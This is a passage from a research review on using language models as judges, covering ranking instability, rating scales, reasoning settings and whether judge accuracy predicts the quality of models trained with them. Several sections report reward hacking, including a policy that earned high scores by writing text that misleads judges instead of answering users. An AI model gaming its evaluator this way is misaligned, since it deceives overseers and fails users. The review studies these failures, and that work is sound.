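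No model was consistently best. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five of the ten models ranked first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first on toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on sentiment with seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth with a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of a model's rank was typically about 2.2 places, compared with about 2.9 if ranks were random, so a single ranking is a poor guide to which model will lead with another prompt or scale.

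The rankings change easily partly because the judges perform so similarly. On sentiment, their average error per sentence ranged only from 0.34 to 0.41 points on the seven-point scale, so for most purposes the choice of judge would hardly matter. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models helped more, reducing average bias by 37% on sentiment and 35% on toxicity.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models check answers to 600 very difficult exam questions. Each judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it. The table shows the accuracy of six of the judges, and each figure is based on 1,200 verdicts.

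| Judge | Access | Basic prompt | Short prompt with examples | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 98.1% | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | proprietary | 97.4% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 97.1% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | proprietary | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

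With the long prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from first to ninth of the ten judges, and GPT-5.6 Terra fell from third to tenth. These drops are too large to be due to chance. Almost all the additional errors were wrong rejections, which rose from 4 to 54 for DeepSeek and from 9 to 56 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The two judges may have followed the long prompt more closely than the others, including its instruction to reject a response with a critical error in its reasoning even if the final answer was right. The basic prompt had no such rule, but the reference labels were the same for both prompts. For 553 of the 600 items, the label was the majority verdict of the judges across all prompts. A judge that applied the stricter rule more faithfully than most would therefore lose accuracy.

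Over all three prompts, the two most accurate judges were open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b at 97.9% and Kimi K3 at 97.4%. The best proprietary judge, GPT-5.5, scored 97.0%. This fits the earlier finding that open-weight judges do well when they have a reference answer. But the consensus-based labels also weaken this evidence, because they favor judges that agree with the majority, which could easily produce gaps this small.

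### Extra guidance and small judges

A longer prompt can also change how much a judge's size appears to matter. Biskupski and Kleber tested five kinds of prompt, including a basic prompt, one with detailed criteria and one that led the judge through its reasoning step by step. They concluded that extra guidance, such as examples of how to judge, helps most models with at least 14 billion parameters, while most smaller models can't make use of it.

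Only five open-weight models with at least 14 billion parameters reached the final round. Qwen2.5 14B and the three models with 32 billion parameters or more did best with the more complex prompts, but the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small did not. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4o did best with the step-by-step prompt, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with simpler ones. The cut-off at 14 billion therefore only roughly describes a few models.

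If the pattern is real, a study that uses only a complex prompt will exaggerate the advantage of large judges. Biskupski and Kleber's selection of models may have done the same, because they eliminated models by average score over all five prompts. A small model that judged well with a basic prompt could have been eliminated for doing badly with the complex ones.

On some tasks, much smaller models benefit from guidance. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 judges a list of criteria for the safety questions in RewardBench. The list defines a proper refusal, for instance, and penalizes refusing a harmless request. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 84.5% for the judge with 1.7 billion (1.7B) parameters and from 84.2% to 95.3% for the 4B judge, so the 1.7B judge with the list matched the 4B judge without it. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0%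 for the smallest judge, which has 0.6B parameters. Some minimum size seems necessary, but it depends on the task and the kind of guidance.

When Biskupski and Kleber had six models review and correct their own first verdicts, nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse. The drop was largest for the two smallest models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, while GPT-4o's F1 fell by only 0.01.

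### Rating scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six AI judges and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the students' average score, measured by the intraclass correlation, which also falls if a judge is consistently too generous or too harsh.

| Judge | Access | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
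|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | proprietary | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | open-weight | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

The two proprietary judges lead on every scale, but GPT-4o's lead over Llama, the best open-weight judge, falls from 0.072 on the first scale to 0.032 on the second, which runs from 0 to 10. This change may partly be noise. When Li and colleagues varied how much randomness Llama used in its answers, its agreement on the 0 to 10 scale ranged from 0.694 to 0.753.

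The direction of the scale can matter as well. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same assessment either way. To allow for ordinary disagreement between runs, the paper computes

effect of reversal = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

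On a set of news summaries, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores in a second normal run but only 80.8% when the rating scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 points. The drop was 24.9 points for the proprietary GPT-4o mini, about 4 for GPT-5.4 and under 3 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, so sensitivity to the scale's direction doesn't separate open-weight from proprietary judges. Using a larger model didn't prevent the problem either, since Qwen3.5-122B was more affected than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

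A simple remedy is to score each answer in both directions, convert the reversed score and average the two. On RewardBench, this raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.3 points for the four open-weight judges and by 1.7 to 3.3 points for the three proprietary ones, though the proprietary estimates are much less certain. Some of the gain comes from fewer ties between answers rather than from correcting the bias.

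Reversing or shifting a scale can change its meaning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Claude Sonnet 5 had the fourth-smallest bias of the ten models when averaged over all four scales, but the smallest when the scale from −3 to 3 was excluded.

### Direct verdicts and written reasoning

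Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench with and without written reasoning, showing every pair of answers in both orders. Each cell gives percent accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Category | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
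| Math and code | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Plain average | 51.9 → 62.0 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

Reasoning added about 10 points on average at every size, so the gaps between sizes stayed the same. But a comparison that lets only one judge reason can be very misleading. The 1.7B judge with reasoning was nearly level with the 4B judge without it, and almost 10 points ahead on math and code. Reasoning multiplied the 1.7B judge's computation by 1.3 to 2.9, depending on the category. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 7 to 9 times as much computation as the basic prompt and helped far less than reasoning did.

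In ProfBench, by contrast, reasoning helped small judges most. Going from minimal to low reasoning effort raised the overall score by 4.4 points for GPT-5 and 18.6 for GPT-5 nano. About three-quarters of GPT-5's gain came from a lower bias index, while about two-thirds of GPT-5 nano's came from better agreement with the experts. The expert criteria probably helped the small model. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, which come without such criteria, Qwen3 0.6B stayed below 50% even with reasoning.

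Reasoning beyond low effort brought little consistent gain. GPT-5's overall score was 76.3 at low effort, 76.7 at medium and 76.0 at high, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 73.6 to 71.9. OpenAI's o4-mini and both gpt-oss judges also scored highest at low effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning improves agreement with experts but also leads judges to score particular models more generously, especially o3. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test on exam questions, judges were 96.4% accurate at low effort and 96.5% at the default setting. Judges in both studies had criteria or a reference answer, so longer reasoning may still help when judges have neither.

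Letting judges reason can also change the order of models from different companies. When limited to one token, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.4 in ProfBench, slightly below the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. With reasoning, it scored 78.1, almost level with the best judge in the study. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7 points from reasoning.

### Unreadable verdicts

As the size comparisons showed, some studies drop unreadable verdicts and others count them as errors. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of its readable verdicts, and 10% of its verdicts are unreadable. Under the first rule, the judge scores 75%. Under the second, it scores

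0.90 × 75% = 67.5%

A second judge that is right 70% of the time and always gives a readable verdict would lose to the first judge under one rule and beat it under the other. If better software could recover the missing verdicts, the first judge's accuracy would be between 67.5% and 77.5%, depending on how many of those verdicts were right.

Counting unreadable verdicts as errors makes sense for a team that needs a verdict on every item and won't retry, but it understates the judge's performance if the team can retry or repair the format. Dropping unreadable verdicts can inflate a judge's score, because they are often concentrated among the hardest items. With Biskupski and Kleber's step-by-step prompt, models with up to 32 billion parameters commonly gave readable verdicts on only 74% to 85% of the jailbreak items, while the proprietary models did not have this problem. The study weighted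 each dataset by the number of readable verdicts, so the jailbreak items counted for less in the scores of judges that gave fewer readable verdicts on them. The effect on the total was small because only 34 of the 534 items were jailbreak items.

Researchers also choose whether their software accepts badly formatted answers. Biskupski and Kleber dropped seven small open-weight models that failed to produce a standard data format reliably. Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar trouble, often leaving out closing brackets, but they considered it too important to exclude and adapted the software to handle its mistakes.

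A very low score can be a sign of a technical fault. In ProfBench, the version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly had a Macro-F1 of 75.5, while the version that reasons had 41.5. Random answers would score about 50, so a fault is a likelier cause of the low score than poor judgment.

Refusals, such as Llama 3.3 70B's, need to be counted separately from malformed answers, because better software can't fix a refusal, though a different prompt might. Bellibatlu and colleagues record the two separately for this reason.

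### A fairer procedure

The comparison would be fairer if researchers tuned a prompt for each judge, with equal effort, on items that aren't in the final test. For example, they could write ten prompts for each judge, try them all on the same 200 tuning items and use the best one in the final test. Biskupski and Kleber did part of this by running every finalist with three prompts, but they identified each judge's best prompt on the same items that produced its score. This inflates the score, just as picking the best of many judges does.

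The prompts may differ in wording, length and examples, but the judging task must be the same. A judge told to reject flawed reasoning and a judge told only to check whether the final answer is right are doing different tasks, so one set of labels can't be correct for both. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

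Each judge should also be free to use its best reasoning setting within the same cost limit. Every judge should get the same number of retries, and the paper should report accuracy twice, once with unreadable verdicts dropped and once with them counted as errors.

Running all the judges with one shared prompt is also useful, because a team that wants to replace the judge in an existing system without rewriting anything needs those results. Results with tuned prompts are for teams willing to do the tuning. If an open-weight judge loses to a proprietary one with the shared prompt but matches it after tuning, the gap arose because the shared prompt suited the proprietary judge better, and a few hours of work on the prompt may cost less than paying for that judge.

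## Whether a larger or more accurate judge trains better models

The studies so far scored judges by comparing their verdicts with labels. A judge used to train a model should instead be scored by how good the trained model becomes, since a judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training method makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the judge checks a list of weighted criteria, as in the experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the reward is

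reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

An answer that meets criteria weighted 5 and 2 but misses one weighted 3 gets a reward of 0.7. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same prompt. With a pairwise judge, developers can instead use online DPO, which trains the policy on pairs of its own new answers that the judge has compared.

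The reward depends only on the judge's score, so training also favors answers that the judge overrates. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If a high-scoring answer is some number of points above average, the share of those points that reflects real quality is, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

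or half if both vary equally. Training can make this worse because it changes the answers. A judge that slightly overrates long answers may do well on a test set where all answers have similar lengths, but a policy can keep writing longer answers for as long as the score rises. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a design that many later studies follow. A fixed "gold" model takes the place of people and labels the data that trains a proxy model. The policy trains on the proxy's scores, and the gold model grades the result. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell.

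Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far such training can usefully go. Let K be the policy's distance from its starting point, measured as KL divergence, and M the number of comparisons that trained the proxy. The achievable improvement then grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

Once K exceeds about log M, further training brings no gain and risks reward hacking. More labels raise this limit only slowly, by about 25% according to the formula when the number of comparisons grows from 3,000 to 300,000. The formula fitted well for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model.

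### Direct and reasoning judges in story writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this design to compare judges of different sizes on creative writing. They paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs as the fixed reference judge, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

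The reference judge then relabeled about 21,800 pairs. Raychev and colleagues used these labels to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained a direct judge to output only a verdict, using supervised fine-tuning, and a reasoning judge to reason before its verdict, using GRPO.

The researchers used these judges to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO for about 460 steps. Each judge compared the policy's two stories in both orders, and the software dropped pairs on which the verdicts canceled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of stories for the reference judge to compare and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

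On the fixed test pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. In training, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
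| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of comparisons. Each setting had a single training run, and a second run might have given a different lead. If the two kinds of judge were equally good and the settings were independent, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time.

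Making the direct judge larger kept improving the policy even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The 4B policy peaked at 1488 with the 4B judge, 1549 with the 8B judge and 1719 with the 14B judge. An 8B policy trained by the 4B judge peaked at 1736, so using a judge 3.5 times larger helped almost as much as doubling the size of the policy. A developer pays for a larger judge only during training but for a larger policy every time someone uses it.

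Larger reasoning judges also tended to train better policies, but less consistently. The policy trained with the 8B reasoning judge peaked at 1507, slightly higher than the 1451 peak with the 14B judge. Each judge had only one run, so this reversal could be due to chance.

### Large and small gains in accuracy

Raychev and colleagues trained the 4B reasoning judge in several ways. Its accuracy on the fixed test was 60.0% before training and 60.7% after STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning. Training it to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised accuracy to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

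The large gain from GRPO also led to a better policy. On a separate rating scale, the policy peaked at 803 with the trained judge and 542 with the untrained one. But a further small gain in accuracy did not help. Among versions of the judge saved during its training, the one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

The trained 4B reasoning judge also provides an example of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, its policy's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 according to the judge itself but fell from 803 to 501 according to the reference judge, though the two scales can't be compared directly. Across all eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

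A policy can have a high reference rating and still have an obvious fault. At the peak of the run with a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that nearly all the others begin the same way.

The study's main weakness is its reference judge, a Qwen3 model that gives direct verdicts and so may share preferences with the direct judges. Raychev and colleagues checked this by having another model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from two of the settings. It chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 41.7% to 63.1%), whereas the reference judge's ratings imply about 75% for the same settings. The check is inconclusive because it used different grading instructions and few stories, but it suggests that part of the direct judge's advantage is specific to the reference judge.

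The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods.

### Meta's opposite result

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used its labels to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then used those judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO.

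All the policies trained with direct judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most got top marks from their own judge while their score from the reference judge fell. With larger direct judges, the reference score fell later and generally peaked higher, as in the story results. With some reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on fixed answers (100 is perfect) and what happened in training.

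| Judge | Agreement | Policy's final rating by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, direct, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation of the reference judge first | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation of the reference judge first | 89.3 | high |

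A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers barely predicted how training with it turned out. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but training with them had opposite results. The 14B direct judge agreed with the reference judge more often than either of them, yet its policies ended with low ratings.

When the researchers read the outputs of a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B, however, they found that it had earned its high ratings by writing text that misleads judges instead of answering the user. Rewriting the reference judge's prompt to guard against this didn't help. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Training against a 4B judge had thus produced outputs that also misled a much larger open-weight judge and a proprietary one. The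 other two policies scored lower on the benchmark.

Both studies found that larger direct judges help, that policies exploit their judges, and that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts the training result. They disagree on whether direct or reasoning judges train policies that the reference judge rates more highly.

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained may explain part of the disagreement. The judges in the story study were trained with GRPO alone, and Meta's judges trained that way also led to reward hacking. Meta's more successful judges were first trained to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Raychev and colleagues could not do this with their reference judge, because it writes no reasoning. They also trained for fewer steps. Meta's policies improved quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, apparently once they had learned to mislead the judge.

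Direct judges did better in the study whose reference judge gave direct verdicts, and reasoning judges did better in the study whose reference judge reasoned. This similarity could explain the conflicting results even if neither kind of judge is better for training, because a policy that exploits a weakness shared by its judge and the reference judge will get high marks from both. Having both reference judges and a group of people grade the same policies would test this explanation.

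### A small probe against an 8B judge

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy with a judge that generates no text. They gave a Qwen3 model a question, an answer and a criterion, and recorded the model's internal activations after it had processed them. Without changing the Qwen3 model, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the answer met the criterion. The probe used to train the policy was itself trained on GPT-4o's labels for 500 answers, which cost about $2.43.

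Xie and colleagues compared probes on Qwen3 models of four sizes with an ordinary 8B Qwen3 judge that writes its verdicts. They used each judge to train the same 4B policy with GRPO on 1,600 science questions. GPT-4o then scored the policy's answers to 100 other questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232 on those questions.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Trained policy's score | 95% interval |
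|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7B probe trained the best policy and took 2.3 hours to do its judging, compared with 25 hours for the 8B written judge. But its lead over that judge, 0.643 to 0.594, is about one standard error if the scores are independent, and each judge trained only one policy.

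The comparison also favors the probes because they were trained to reproduce the verdicts of GPT-4o, which then graded the policies. The 8B written judge had seen none of GPT-4o's labels. Two other checks confirm that training with the 1.7B probe improved the policy. In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times. The policy's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. But neither check included the policy trained with the 8B written judge, so they can't confirm that the probe was the better judge for training.

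Larger probes judge fixed answers more accurately, but the policy trained with the 1.7B probe scores highest. This is probably because the 8B probe gave nearly every answer a very high score. In eight groups of four answers from late in training, it scored every answer above 0.95. Its scores within a group typically varied by 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. GRPO divides by this variation, so it magnifies tiny differences that may be mostly noise.

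The reason the scores became so uniform is less clear. The 8B probe may never have been able to tell the policy's answers apart, or the policy may have learned to exploit the probe. One of the policy's answers contained repeated stray formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a zero. That is consistent with exploitation, but a single example is weak evidence.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A judge's accuracy measures how often it ranks answers correctly, not how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a judge gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model being trained is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They also proved that a less accurate judge can train the model faster if it scores those answers further apart. The best judge depends on the model being trained, since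 a judge may give clearly different scores to one model's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

Zhang and colleagues found that having judges rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did. Ratings produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups of answers.

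The same experiments allow a rough comparison of judge sizes. With true-or-false verdicts, gpt-oss-20b trained a better policy than Qwen2.5-3B in seven of eight cases, by about 0.01 on average on a scale where 1 is perfect. The larger judge may have benefited from the choice of final grader, gpt-oss-120b, which is from the same model family. Its advantage disappeared when both judges gave the verdict before explaining it, with the 3B judge training the better policy in four cases, the worse one in three, and tying in one. Explaining first may have made the smaller judge's verdicts less accurate.

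Two judges with the same accuracy can also err on different answers. Raychev and colleagues point out that how much a wrong verdict changes the policy, and in which direction, depends on the pair of answers being compared. Accuracy on a test set counts every error equally, and the test set contains none of the answers the policy will write later.

### What accuracy on a fixed test predicts

Accuracy is a better guide to a judge's usefulness when the judge only has to pick from finished answers. In this method, called best-of-N, a model writes N answers and the judge picks one, so the model never adapts to the judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between judges' benchmark accuracy and their success at best-of-N. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, answers picked by a judge beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from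 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40.

The evidence is weaker for training. Malik and colleagues consider benchmark accuracy a helpful signal but warn that the top-scoring judge can train a much worse policy if the judge and policy come from different model lineages. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers judgments tailored to individual users, introduced a benchmark that predicted the ranking after training better than two older ones, but its rank correlation was only 0.37.

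A fixed test can therefore rule out some poor judges, such as the untrained 4B judge of stories, but it isn't enough to choose between judges whose scores differ by a few points. Even a large gap in accuracy doesn't always predict which judge will train the better policy, since the 8B written judge in the science study had by far the lowest accuracy but trained the second-best policy.

These training experiments also don't show whether a proprietary judge would train better models than an open-weight one, because every judge that supplied rewards was open-weight. A team choosing between two judges would learn more from a short training run with each. People, or a judge from an unrelated family, should then grade the resulting policies. Someone should also read a sample of the outputs, since reading them in Meta's study revealed what the ratings did not show.
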